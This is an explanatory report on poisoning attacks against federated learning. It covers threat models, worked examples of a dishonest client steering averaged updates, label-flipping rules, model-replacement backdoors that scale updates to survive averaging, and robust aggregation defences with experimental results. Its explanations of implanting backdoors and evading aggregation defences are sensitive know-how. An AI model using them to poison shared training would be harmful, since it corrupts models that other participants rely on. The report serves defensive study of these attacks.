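# Label-flipping and backdoor poisoning in federated learning: threat models, attacker shares and how attacks are simulated

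## What is federated learning, and what can a dishonest participant do to it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) and designed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the method's uses.

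Every client therefore directly influences a model that all the others will use. A dishonest client can train on false data or send back a change that no honest training would have produced, and the server has few ways to tell. Tests of defences often use two attacks. In label flipping, the attacker gives training examples wrong labels without changing their content. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on inputs that contain a certain pattern or feature, called the trigger, and behave normally on all other inputs.

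### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and Avent and colleagues divide a typical round into five steps. First, the server picks some of the eligible clients; a phone may be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, these clients download the current shared model and a training program. Third, each client runs the program on its own data, usually making several small corrections to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Fourth, the server collects and combines the clients' updates, each of which is the difference between the model a client ended with and the model it received. Fifth, the server applies the combined update to the shared model.

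In this report, *N* is the total number of clients and *n* is the number the server picks in each round. Of those *n*, *f* are compromised, meaning an attacker controls their data or software. *M* is the compromised share of all *N* clients.

The plain way of combining updates is a weighted average, which McMahan and colleagues call Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. If client *k* holds $d_k$ training examples, the picked clients hold $d$ examples between them, and $\Delta_k$ is client *k*'s update, then

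$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{d_k}{d}\,\Delta_k$$

Here *w* stands for the parameters of the shared model. Real models have millions of parameters, but this example uses just one. Suppose its value is 2.0 and the server picks four clients. Anna, Ben and Dana hold 100 examples each and Carl holds 200, so Carl's weight is 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each. Their updates are +0.5 (Anna), +0.3 (Ben), +0.2 (Carl) and +0.3 (Dana). The weighted sum is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.30, so the parameter moves to 2.3. Many experiments weight every client equally, which here would give a change of 0.325.

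Now suppose Dana is dishonest and wants the parameter to land on 1.0. The three honest clients contribute +0.24, so Dana needs to contribute −1.24. Her weight is 0.2, so she submits −1.24 / 0.2 = −6.2. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, used the same calculation to prove the general case that under any fixed weighted sum of updates, one client that can send any update can force any result. The proof assumes the attacker knows the other clients' updates, which a real attacker would have to guess. Weighting by data adds a smaller weakness, because the server cannot check how many examples a client holds. If Dana reports 500 examples instead of 100, her weight rises from 0.2 to 0.56.

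### Phones and hospitals

How much one dishonest client matters depends heavily on what the clients are. In cross-device training, they are phones or other personal devices. Avent and colleagues give typical ranges of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 picked by the server per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. With ten million phones, 1,000 picked per round and 3,000 rounds, a given phone would take part 0.3 times on average, and about three in four would never take part.

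In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals. There may be as few as two, though *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the usual number at dozens or hundreds, and commonly all of them train in every round. One compromised hospital out of ten then contributes a tenth of the updates in every round, whereas an attacker who controls one phone among ten million may take part in one round or none. An experiment in which all 50 clients train in every round resembles cross-silo training, whatever application the paper describes.

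### What the server can see

The server receives updates but never the training data, so it cannot look for wrong labels or planted triggers. The updates are hard to judge on their own because clients' data are usually not IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning that different clients' data follow different distributions. An honest client who types in a rare dialect, for example, will send an unusual update.

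Even a single update can reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of one kind of update show exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server as well. This works because the server needs only the sum of the updates to compute an average, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) notes.

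In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 5, 3 and 2. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 11, and the second and third share 25. The first client sends 5 + 40 + 11 = 56, the second sends 3 − 40 + 25 = −12, and the third sends 2 − 11 − 25 = −34. None of these figures reveals anything useful alone, but they add up to 10, the true sum. The full protocol does this with vectors that have one entry for each model parameter. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol less than doubles the communication and still works if up to a third of the devices drop out midway.

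The same masking protects a dishonest client. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) notes that secure aggregation makes its attack easier, because the server can't spot an odd update or trace it to its sender. The server would see only the total, not Dana's −6.2.

### Goal, knowledge, access and timing

A claim that a defence "stops poisoning" means little unless we know what the attacker was allowed to do. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) classifies attackers by objective, knowledge and capabilities, and divides capabilities into access to the client's device and the timing of the attack.

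An attacker's broadest goal is to make the model do worse on all inputs. The loss can be small. In an example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, a handwriting model that would reach 85 percent accuracy in honest training ends up between 78 and 82 percent. Its operator has never seen the higher figure, so they may assume the lower one is the best available. A narrower goal is to damage one class or a few chosen inputs, for instance by making the model read one digit as another. A backdoor attacker wants the model to give a chosen output wherever the trigger appears, while keeping its ordinary accuracy high so that nobody investigates.

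Papers use inconsistent terms for these goals. General damage is usually called "untargeted", but Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish the two. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, treat backdoors as one kind of targeted attack and rate them much weaker than untargeted attacks because they affect only some inputs. An attacker who needs only one road sign misread would not judge an attack by how many inputs it affects.

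An attacker either has no access to the shared model or can read its parameters and outputs in full, depending on how much of the client they control. Someone who has taken over the client's software sees everything the server sends, while someone who only feeds bad data into an untouched app sees none of it. This difference explains why two leading surveys seem to disagree about which case is normal. Avent and colleagues expect the attacker to see the model, because the server sends it to every selected client. Shejwalkar and colleagues (two of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper) call no access the most practical case. They argue that the model in training is separate from the one the phone uses for predictions, so an attacker must break into the device to read it.

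Most of the later evidence depends on what the attacker can access. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the local training data, and the training software runs as intended. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the software and can alter the training or the update itself. Every data-poisoning attack works by producing a bad update, so an attacker who can write updates directly can reproduce it. The reverse is not true in general, as a small example from Shejwalkar and colleagues shows. The function max(*x*, *y*) has a slope of either 0 or 1 with respect to each input, so no training data can produce a slope of 5, but an attacker who writes the update can enter 5. The size of the gap for real models is an empirical question. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result. Model poisoning requires breaking into each device,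 so Shejwalkar and colleagues expect a model-poisoning attacker to control about a tenth as many clients as a data-poisoning attacker.

An attacker may act once, before training begins, or return and adapt as training goes on. A single act can still have repeated effects, because a phone whose labels are wrong from the start will send a bad update each time the server picks it.

An attacker may see the whole model or none of it, poison the data or the model, and act once or repeatedly. Of these eight combinations, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two practical. In one, the attacker poisons data once, before training, without seeing the model. In the other, the attacker sees the whole model and poisons it repeatedly. They argue that an attacker who controls the software can also see the model, which rules out model poisoning without seeing it. An attacker who can see the whole model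 would waste that advantage by poisoning only data or acting only once. An attacker who cannot see the model has nothing to adapt to, and so gains little by poisoning data repeatedly.

The argument is applied only to general damage, and for that goal it is sound, though its last step is weaker than the others. An attacker can keep supplying fresh bad data without adapting it. A dishonest member of a cross-silo project takes part in every round and receives the model legitimately, and may find it easier to tamper with records than with professionally maintained software.

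### Where label flipping and backdoors belong

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning that requires no knowledge of the model. In its classic form, the attacker changes the labels once. To damage the model in general, the attacker scrambles the labels of all classes; to target one class, the attacker relabels its examples as another class.

An attacker can insert a backdoor by either route. Through data alone, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to the chosen one, and the ordinary training software learns to associate the two. The trigger can also be a natural feature of the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a model that labels every car that has a racing stripe as a bird, which requires no tampering with the picture when the model is in use.

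An attacker who controls the update can train a backdoored model and scale up the resulting update before sending it, so that averaging with the honest updates doesn't cancel it out and the backdoored model replaces the shared one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement. They compared it with data poisoning on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To make the model produce the attacker's word half the time, data poisoning needed 400 compromised participants (0.5 percent), while model replacement needed 8 (0.01 percent).

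| Attack | Goal | Access | Knowledge of the model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, all classes | General damage | Data only | None needed | Usually once |
| Label flipping, one class to another | Damage to one class | Data only | None needed | Usually once |
| Backdoor through data | Chosen output on the trigger | Data only | None needed | Once or repeatedly |
| Backdoor through the update | Chosen output on the trigger | Client's software | Full | One round or several |

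Some attacks fit more than one row of the table. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the compromised clients edit photographs so that a person appears to wear black sunglasses, then train on the clean and edited versions together, with an objective that rewards both ordinary accuracy and the backdoor. The attacker poisons the data but must also control the training software. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call such combinations hybrid in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, and include model replacement among them.

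Opinions differ on whether gradual attacks or model replacement deserves more attention. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) regards the gradual attack, in which several clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds, as the realistic one because it needs no privileged access. On this view, model replacement late in training assumes a stronger attacker than most deployments will face.

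### How the server can combine updates

Averaging fails against Dana because it doesn't limit the size of her contribution. Robust aggregation rules try to impose a limit. The four updates from the earlier example, now +0.5, +0.3, +0.2 and Dana's −6.2, illustrate the simpler rules. If all four participants had trained honestly, the equally weighted average would have been +0.325.

Their average is −1.3. Averaging takes little computation and is accurate when every participant is honest, and Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2022 that it was the only aggregation rule in practical use.

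Norm bounding limits the overall size of each update (its norm) by shrinking any larger update to the limit before averaging. With a limit of 0.5, Dana's −6.2 becomes −0.5 and the average is +0.125. She can still lower the average, but she can no longer set it to any value she wants.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. Here the two middle values are 0.2 and 0.3, so the median is +0.25, and it would be the same if Dana had sent −6,000. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses this method together with the trimmed mean.

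The trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time, discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest. Dropping one value from each end again leaves 0.2 and 0.3, which average to +0.25. The server has to choose how much to trim in advance, which amounts to guessing how many clients are compromised.

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update as a whole by adding up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* is the number of attackers the rule is meant to withstand. It keeps only the update with the lowest score. The score leaves out distant updates because some attackers could otherwise send extreme values to pull the centre of the group towards an accomplice's update. Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients to withstand one attacker, so four are too few.

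Bulyan adds a second filter to Krum. It runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of plausible updates, then, for each parameter, averages the values in that set that are closest to the median. This guards against an update that looks ordinary as a whole but has extreme values in a few parameters. Bulyan needs more honest clients than Krum does.

Each rule works only up to some share of bad updates, and some reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Without an attack, averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 percent accuracy. The median reached 84.2, Bulyan 81.1 and Krum 46.9. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several well-scoring updates, reached 86.2, so much of Krum's loss seems to come from relying on one client's update when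 no client's data resemble the whole.

Secure aggregation is another obstacle, because every rule except averaging depends on the size or values of individual updates. Avent and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs that let a client show its update is below the ceiling without revealing it, so norm bounding can in principle be combined with secure aggregation. They found no general solution for rules that sort or compare updates.

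### Measuring the damage

Two percentages describe the outcome of most experiments. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that it gives the attacker's chosen label. For a backdoor, the attacked inputs are test images that contain the trigger, and for label flipping aimed at one class, they are the test images of that class.

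Suppose a model labels 8,600 of 10,000 clean images correctly, so its main-task accuracy is 86 percent. The experimenter then adds the trigger to the 9,000 images that do not already belong to the attacker's chosen class. If the model assigns 8,100 of these to that class, the attack success rate is 90 percent. The other 1,000 images are left out because a model with no backdoor would label most of them correctly, which would give it an attack success rate close to 10 percent.

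An attack that aims for general damage has no chosen label, so it has no attack success rate. Its effect is measured as the fall in main-task accuracy compared with the same training without an attacker. A backdoor can succeed completely without changing main-task accuracy, so a defence evaluated only on accuracy has not been tested against backdoors.

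## How does label flipping work, and how much damage does it do?

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, pointed out that even non-experts can flip labels, because the attack doesn't require access to the client's software or knowledge of the model. Researchers usually cite their experiments for how much damage the attack does, although later work has revised their findings for clients whose data differ from one another.

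### Which labels change, and to what

In the simplest rule, used by Tolpegin and colleagues, the attacker picks a source class and a target class. Every compromised client relabels all its source-class examples as the target class and leaves its other labels unchanged. If the source is dog and the target is cat, a client with 100 dogs and 100 cats trains on 200 examples labelled cat and none labelled dog.

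Inverse flipping changes nearly every label. If the *C* classes are numbered from 0 to *C* − 1, label *l* becomes *C* − 1 − *l*, so with ten classes, 0 and 9 are swapped, as are 1 and 8. With an odd number of classes, this formula would leave the middle label unchanged. Shejwalkar and colleagues give *C* − *l* for that case, which changes the middle label but maps label 0 to a class that doesn't exist, so the code has to handle label 0 separately.

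In random flipping, each label changes with a fixed probability to a class drawn at random. Researchers who study training with faulty labels call this symmetric noise. Asymmetric noise instead follows a fixed map between similar classes, such as deer to horse in *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022).

In the most elaborate rule, the attacker trains a stand-in model on the compromised clients' own data and gives each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this beats inverse flipping only on some datasets, and that it is weaker when the stand-in's architecture differs from the shared model's. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, used the current shared model instead of a stand-in to choose the least likely label. Both papers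 call the attack dynamic label flipping, but the 2024 version makes the much stronger assumption that the attacker can read the shared model throughout training.

Recent papers have added simpler variants. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026), the attackers move every label up by one, with 9 becoming 0. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), they swap neighbouring classes in pairs.

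| Rule | New label for class *l*, with ten classes | What a CIFAR-10 dog (class 5) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One class to another | The target if *l* is the source, otherwise unchanged | Cat, if the attack is dog to cat |
| Inverse | 9 − *l* | Deer |
| Cyclic | *l* + 1, with 9 becoming 0 | Frog |
| Pair swap | 0 and 1 trade places, 2 and 3, and so on | Deer |
| Random | Any other class, with a fixed probability | Any other class |
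| Least likely | The class a model finds least probable | Depends on the image |

Two experiments with "30 percent label flipping" may differ by a factor of ten in the number of false labels, because one may change every label on a compromised client while the other relabels only one class of ten and leaves 90 percent of the client's labels intact.

### What a false label does to the update

An image classifier has an output layer with one output per class, and a final step turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Training moves each output in the direction that shrinks its error, which is the predicted probability minus the correct value (1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others).

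Suppose the model is given an image of a dog and assigns a probability of 0.7 to dog, 0.2 to cat and 0.1 in total to the other eight classes. With the correct label, the error is −0.3 for dog and +0.2 for cat, so training raises the dog output and lowers the cat output. If the label is changed to cat, the errors become +0.7 for dog and −0.8 for cat, so training lowers the dog output and raises the cat output, both by larger amounts. The errors for the other eight classes are the same under either label.

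As the model improves, honest clients' errors shrink towards zero, while the attackers' errors on source-class images stay large. Their updates therefore differ until the end of training, and the difference is concentrated in the parameters that feed the source-class and target-class outputs. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) built a defence on this pattern in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*.

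In a large network, changes to the output-layer parameters for the two flipped classes are easy to miss. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a model of about 11 million parameters twice on CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with its cats relabelled as dogs. The two full updates were almost the same length and only 0.41 degrees apart. The angle was 69 degrees in the output layer alone and 115 degrees for the cat and dog outputs, where the poisoned update was nearly three times as long as the honest one. A rule such as Krum, which compares whole updates, has very little difference to detect here.

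Each error lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label, which also limits the attack. A client that only flips labels can't produce anything close to Dana's −6.2.

### How many false labels does it take to change an answer?

Training moves a model's predicted probabilities toward the values at which its errors cancel out. If 30 percent of clear dog images are labeled as cats, the errors cancel at a dog probability of 0.7, so the model still classifies these images as dogs. A minority of false labels should therefore change the classification only of images that were already ambiguous.

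With two classes, it is easy to work out which images those are. Let *p* be the probability, judging by honest data, that an image belongs to the source class. The attacker flips a share *M* of source-class labels to the target. Among images like this one, the share that still carry the source label is *p*(1 − *M*). A model fitted to all the clients' data pooled together answers "source" only if this exceeds one half, that is, if

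$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-M)}$$

With no attack, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.556 when *M* is 10 percent, 0.625 at 20 percent, 0.714 at 30 percent and 0.833 at 40 percent. At 50 percent it reaches 1, which no image's probability can exceed. Each additional ten points of flipped labels raises the threshold more than the previous ten. An image with *p* = 0.7 is still classified correctly at 20 percent, where its source probability falls to 0.56, but is misclassified at 30 percent, where it falls to 0.49. In a problem with more classes, the source still beats the target only if the target's honest probability is less than 1 − 2*M* times the source's. At 30 percent, a dog image is therefore no longer classified as a dog if its honest probability of being a cat is at least 40 percent of its honest probability of being a dog.

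The effect of label flipping depends heavily on whether the attacker flips labels in one direction or both. Statisticians call the one-way case "one-sided" label noise, as does *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013). If the attacker flips the same share of labels in both directions, the source share becomes *p*(1 − *M*) + (1 − *p*)*M*. As long as *M* is below 50 percent, this exceeds one half exactly when *p* does. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) cites as a known result that, with two classes, symmetric noise leaves the best possible decision unchanged up to a noise rate of one half. One-way flips shift the threshold but keep the images in the same order, since *p*(1 − *M*) rises with *p*. For noise that depends only on the true class, *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) concludes that the only remaining difficulty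 is finding the right threshold. A server could move the threshold back if it knew *M*, but it doesn't have that information.

The calculation assumes that the attacker flips the labels of source images regardless of how the images look, that every label counts equally, and that the model fits the pooled data perfectly. *M* here is a share of labels, which equals the attacker share only if every client holds the same number of source-class images.

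Federated training breaks these assumptions. The server picks only some clients in each round, so the share of false labels varies from round to round. If ten of 50 clients are compromised and the server picks five at random each round, one of the five is an attacker on average. But about 5 percent of rounds have three or more attackers, and most of the dog labels in those rounds are false. With 15 compromised clients, this happens in 15 percent of rounds. Each client also makes many corrections to its own copy of the model before the server averages the copies, so the result may differ from a model trained on everyone's data at once.

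### The 2020 experiments

Tolpegin and colleagues simulated 50 clients over 200 rounds. In each round, the server picked five clients and combined their updates by plain averaging. The data was split at random, so every client had roughly the same mix of classes. For CIFAR-10, each client had about 1,000 images, 100 of them dogs. Between 2 and 50 percent of the clients, chosen at random, were compromised from the start. By default, they ran each setting ten times and averaged the results.

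The main measure was source-class recall, the percentage of source-class test images that the model labels correctly. The table shows the drop in recall, in percentage points, for one attack on CIFAR-10 (dog to cat) and two on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Attack | 2% of clients | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
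| Trouser to dress | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

Without an attack, the model recognised about 69 percent of dogs. With 30 percent of clients compromised, it recognised 19.7 percent, and with 40 percent compromised, it recognised none. These figures are not precise to the decimal place. A separate measurement of the dog-to-cat attack with 10 percent of clients compromised, also averaged over ten runs, gave a loss of 6.1 points instead of 7.9.

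At 40 percent, the model misclassified every dog, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 percent. Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so losing all 69 points of recall on them costs about 6.9 points of accuracy, and gains on other classes offset some of that loss. At 10 percent, for instance, recall on cats rose by 3 points, because a model that predicts "cat" more often also gets more cats right. Recall on the other eight classes barely changed. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could miss the attack, especially with 100 classes instead of ten.

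The damage grows faster than the attacker share, as the threshold calculation predicts, but the calculation fits the results badly in other respects. It predicts that the model will still classify clear images of dogs correctly at 40 percent, yet the model misclassified every dog. This is probably partly because attackers sometimes form a majority by chance, since almost a third of rounds at that share include three or more of them. Also contrary to the calculation, the classes that the model already confused were not the easiest to attack. Before any attack, the model mistook 200 test dogs for cats but only 16 airplanes for birds. With 10 percent of clients compromised, flipping airplane to bird reduced recall by 10.2 points and flipping dog to cat reduced it by 7.9. At 30 percent, the two attacks did almost equal damage. Tolpegin and colleagues concluded that an attacker would have trouble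 predicting which pair of classes is most vulnerable.

### When the attackers take part

To test whether the timing of an attack matters, Tolpegin and colleagues let the compromised clients take part only before round 75 or only from round 75 onwards. Early poisoning lowered recall while the attack lasted, but recall recovered quickly afterwards and ended about where it would have been without the attack, although a few CIFAR-10 runs took another 50 to 100 rounds to get there.

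With late poisoning, recall fell sharply when the server happened to pick several attackers and recovered as soon as it picked fewer. It could drop by 40 to 60 percentage points in a single round when three or four more attackers took part than in the round before. Final recall therefore depended heavily on whether the last round included an attacker. In the dog-to-cat attack, it was 57.5 percent if that round included at least one attacker and 73.1 percent if it didn't. Averaged over three attacks, the difference was 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST.

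These swings are largely due to the small number of clients per round. One attacker among five clients supplies a fifth of the average, and the next round can easily have no attackers or three. With 1,000 clients per round, the attackers' share would stay close to its expected value, and the final round would matter much less. The experiments show that the effect of flipped labels can fade quickly, but the gap of 12 or 24 points is specific to this set-up. An operator could also avoid the gap by not automatically releasing the model from the last round.

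An attacker may be able to take part more often than honest clients. Many honest phones are unavailable during the day because they aren't charging, whereas an attacker can leave a phone plugged in. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by raising the chance that each place in a round went to a compromised client to between 60 and 90 percent. When at least 10 percent of all clients were compromised, recall fell by more than 20 points in some settings, and the drop grew with availability. Below 10 percent, extra availability made little difference because there were too few compromised clients to fill the places. With 2 percent compromised, for example, there was only one, which could fill at most one of the five places in a round.

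### Counting labels instead of clients

Rahman and colleagues tested larger shares of false labels, with 10 to 40 percent of clients compromised and every class affected. Their main experiment divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients, all of which trained in each of 100 rounds. The class mix differed moderately from client to client. In some runs each attacker relabelled only part of its data, so the effect of the number of attackers can be separated from the effect of the number of false labels.

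| Compromised clients | Share of their labels flipped | Approximate share of all labels flipped | Accuracy with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10% | 74.3% |
| 40% | A quarter | 10% | 73.6% |
| 40% | Half | 20% | 71.9% |
| 30% | All | 30% | 61.0% |
| 40% | All | 40% | 44.2% |

The runs with about 10 percent false labels ended within a point of each other in accuracy, although one had four times as many attackers. This suggests that the share of false labels predicts damage better than the number of attackers does. Accuracy barely changes until 20 percent of labels are false, then falls sharply, which supports the finding of Tolpegin and colleagues that damage accelerates.

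The damage is also much greater than the idealised calculation predicts. A pair swap flips labels in both directions, which in theory changes nothing until half of them are false. A small model normally reads MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with almost 99 percent accuracy. When 40 percent of clients were attackers, accuracy under plain averaging fell to about 50 percent, and nearly all the errors went to the swapped digit. At that share, honest labels outnumber false ones only 60 to 40, and imperfect training can erase that margin. Each client here made three passes over its own labels before every averaging step. Jebreel and colleagues also attacked MNIST, but they changed only sevens to ones and trained in much smaller steps. Plain averaging performed well in their experiment with evenly divided data.

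Uneven data separate clients from labels even more clearly. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, had ten clients refine the last layer of a model that already recognised simple sketches, and the attackers relabelled circles as donuts. Five compromised clients had no effect: the model called 0.6 percent of circles donuts, the same as with no attack. Three compromised clients raised this to 12.6 percent. The five held only 21 percent of all the circles, whereas the three, a different random draw, held 64 percent. When all ten clients were compromised, the figure was 97.8 percent. (The same five clients had much more success with a backdoor, which doesn't depend on holding circles.)

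Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute this to the pooled labels, which favour "donut" only when most circles carry that label. By the threshold calculation, though, flipping 64 percent of the circles should have made the model classify every circle as a donut. Training stopped after 50 rounds, while the figure was still rising slowly. The test was also easy, since 403 of the 500 test circles had been used to train the original model, and the clients' own drawings were ones that model had found unusually hard. Each setting was run only once, so the contrast between three clients and five is more reliable than the exact figure of 12.6 percent.

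A client can also make its false labels count for more by training on them more often. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied this in models that generate images of a requested class. They found that the damage to what the images depict grows in proportion to the effective strength of the poisoning, whereas the classifiers above show a sudden drop. The distance from the true distribution of images grows only with the square of that strength, so measures that ignore the labels detect weak attacks poorly.

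### Why plain averaging can beat robust rules

Robust aggregation seems the obvious answer to a minority of bad updates, but Peng and colleagues proved that against false labels it can be worse than no defence. They compared the error that remains however long training goes on. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient (the correction its data call for) and the honest average. When honest data differ so much that a client with false labels stands out no more than an honest one, the remaining error grows like

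$$M^2\xi^2 \ \text{ for averaging,} \qquad \frac{M^2\xi^2}{(1-2M)^2} \ \text{ for the trimmed mean.}$$

With 10 percent of clients compromised, the second expression is about 1.6 times the first, and with 30 percent it is 6.25 times the first. Both are upper bounds that leave out constants, so they describe how the error grows but don't predict accuracy. But Peng and colleagues proved that no rule that treats clients alike can improve on the growth rate of averaging in this situation. The proof depends on the ceiling described earlier on how far false labels can pull an update, so it doesn't cover an attacker who writes the update directly.

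Their experiments used ten clients, one of them compromised. When data was divided at random, the robust rules generally did well, and on one simple MNIST model they clearly beat averaging. When each client held a single class, every method lost accuracy, and averaging lost the least. This split is very harsh because the compromised client holds every example of its class, so no rule could recover the true labels. A rule that discards unusual updates also discards updates from honest clients who are the only source of a class. Tolpegin and colleagues had tested only identically distributed data, where this problem doesn't arise.

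The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) advises servers to filter updates more conservatively when clients' data differ, and to look for a trusted signal, such as a small validation set, when the data differ strongly.

### Two defences designed for flipped labels

Tolpegin and colleagues found that attackers' updates form a separate cluster when one compares only the parameters feeding the source class's output, but their method has to try each class as the possible source. LFighter, a later defence by Jebreel and colleagues, avoids this by treating the two outputs with the largest gradients as the suspect classes. It sorts clients into two groups by those gradients and discards the smaller or more tightly packed group, on the assumption that attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do. If each client holds only one class, LFighter instead forms many groups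 and looks for two that concern the same class.

In Jebreel and colleagues' original tests, LFighter withstood up to 50 percent attackers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, with both evenly and unevenly divided data. It has done less well in other settings. Peng and colleagues found that it performed worse than plain averaging when each client held one class. Rahman and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent attackers. It caught all of them when the data were evenly divided, but only 46 percent when the data were moderately uneven. In the uneven case it reached 59 percent accuracy, with large differences between runs. Jebreel and colleagues had used the same dataset, model type, number of clients and degree of unevenness, but their attackers relabelled only dogs as cats. Rahman and colleagues' attackers swapped all ten classes, so LFighter, which examines two outputs,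 used only a fifth of the evidence.

In AntiFLipper, Rahman and colleagues' own defence, each client reports how accurately the shared model predicts its local labels. A client with false labels should report low accuracy, but so might an honest client with difficult data. Suppose the model gets 90 percent of ships right and 50 percent of dogs. An honest client with 20 ships and 80 dogs will report 58 percent, which looks suspicious if the average is 75. AntiFLipper therefore collects counts for each class, calculates the accuracy expected from the client's mix (here, 58 percent), and scores the reported accuracy only on its difference from that figure. It also checks whether the direction of the client's output-layer update is unusual compared with the median of all clients' updates. Clients that repeatedly fail lose influence and are eventually excluded, though the server never excludes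 more than 40 percent of all clients.

With 40 percent attackers and moderately uneven data, AntiFLipper caught every attacker in all three runs, excluded no honest client and reached 72.0 percent accuracy. Plain averaging reached 44.2 percent, and the best of the other defences reached 69.2 percent but needed 100 correctly labelled examples at the server. In runs with very uneven data and no attackers, a version of AntiFLipper that used the raw accuracy reports, without correcting for class mix, excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients. The full version excluded none, but its final accuracy was 54.3 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for plain averaging.

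An attacker can also lie by reporting the model's accuracy on the original, correct labels. The check on the update's direction still caught every attacker that did this when the data was moderately uneven, but with very uneven data AntiFLipper caught only one of 24 and was no more accurate than plain averaging. Honest updates already point in many directions when data is that uneven, so the attackers' updates don't stand out. The correction for class mix also fails, because a few attackers may hold most of a class, so their own reports largely determine the accuracy the server expects of them.

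## How is a backdoor inserted, and how long does it last?

An attacker who flips labels has to outweigh the updates from honest clients, who hold correctly labelled images of the same kind. A backdoor attacker largely avoids this problem, because the false labels apply only to inputs that contain the trigger, and honest clients may have no such inputs. However, averaging weakens the poisoned update before it reaches the shared model, and later rounds of honest training gradually remove the backdoor.

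### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a pixel pattern, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The attacker adds it to training images, and later to any image they want the model to misclassify. In a small experiment in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, 10 of 30 clients altered the first row of pixels in images of handwritten zeros and labelled them as nines.

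A pixel-pattern backdoor works only if someone edits the digital image while the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider it strictly weaker than an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that even an unpoisoned model misclassifies it. They argue that an attacker who can edit the input at that stage does not need to poison the training.

A semantic trigger avoids this problem because it is a feature of the scene or text itself. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides backdoors into artificial ones, whose trigger someone has to add, and semantic ones. The feature can be common, such as a car's colour, or something only the attacker would bring, such as an unusual hat. With a common feature, the backdoor works without any further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement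 as a stop sign. A backdoor would make every car that uses the model misread every copy of the advertisement, so the attacker would not have to alter hundreds of billboards.

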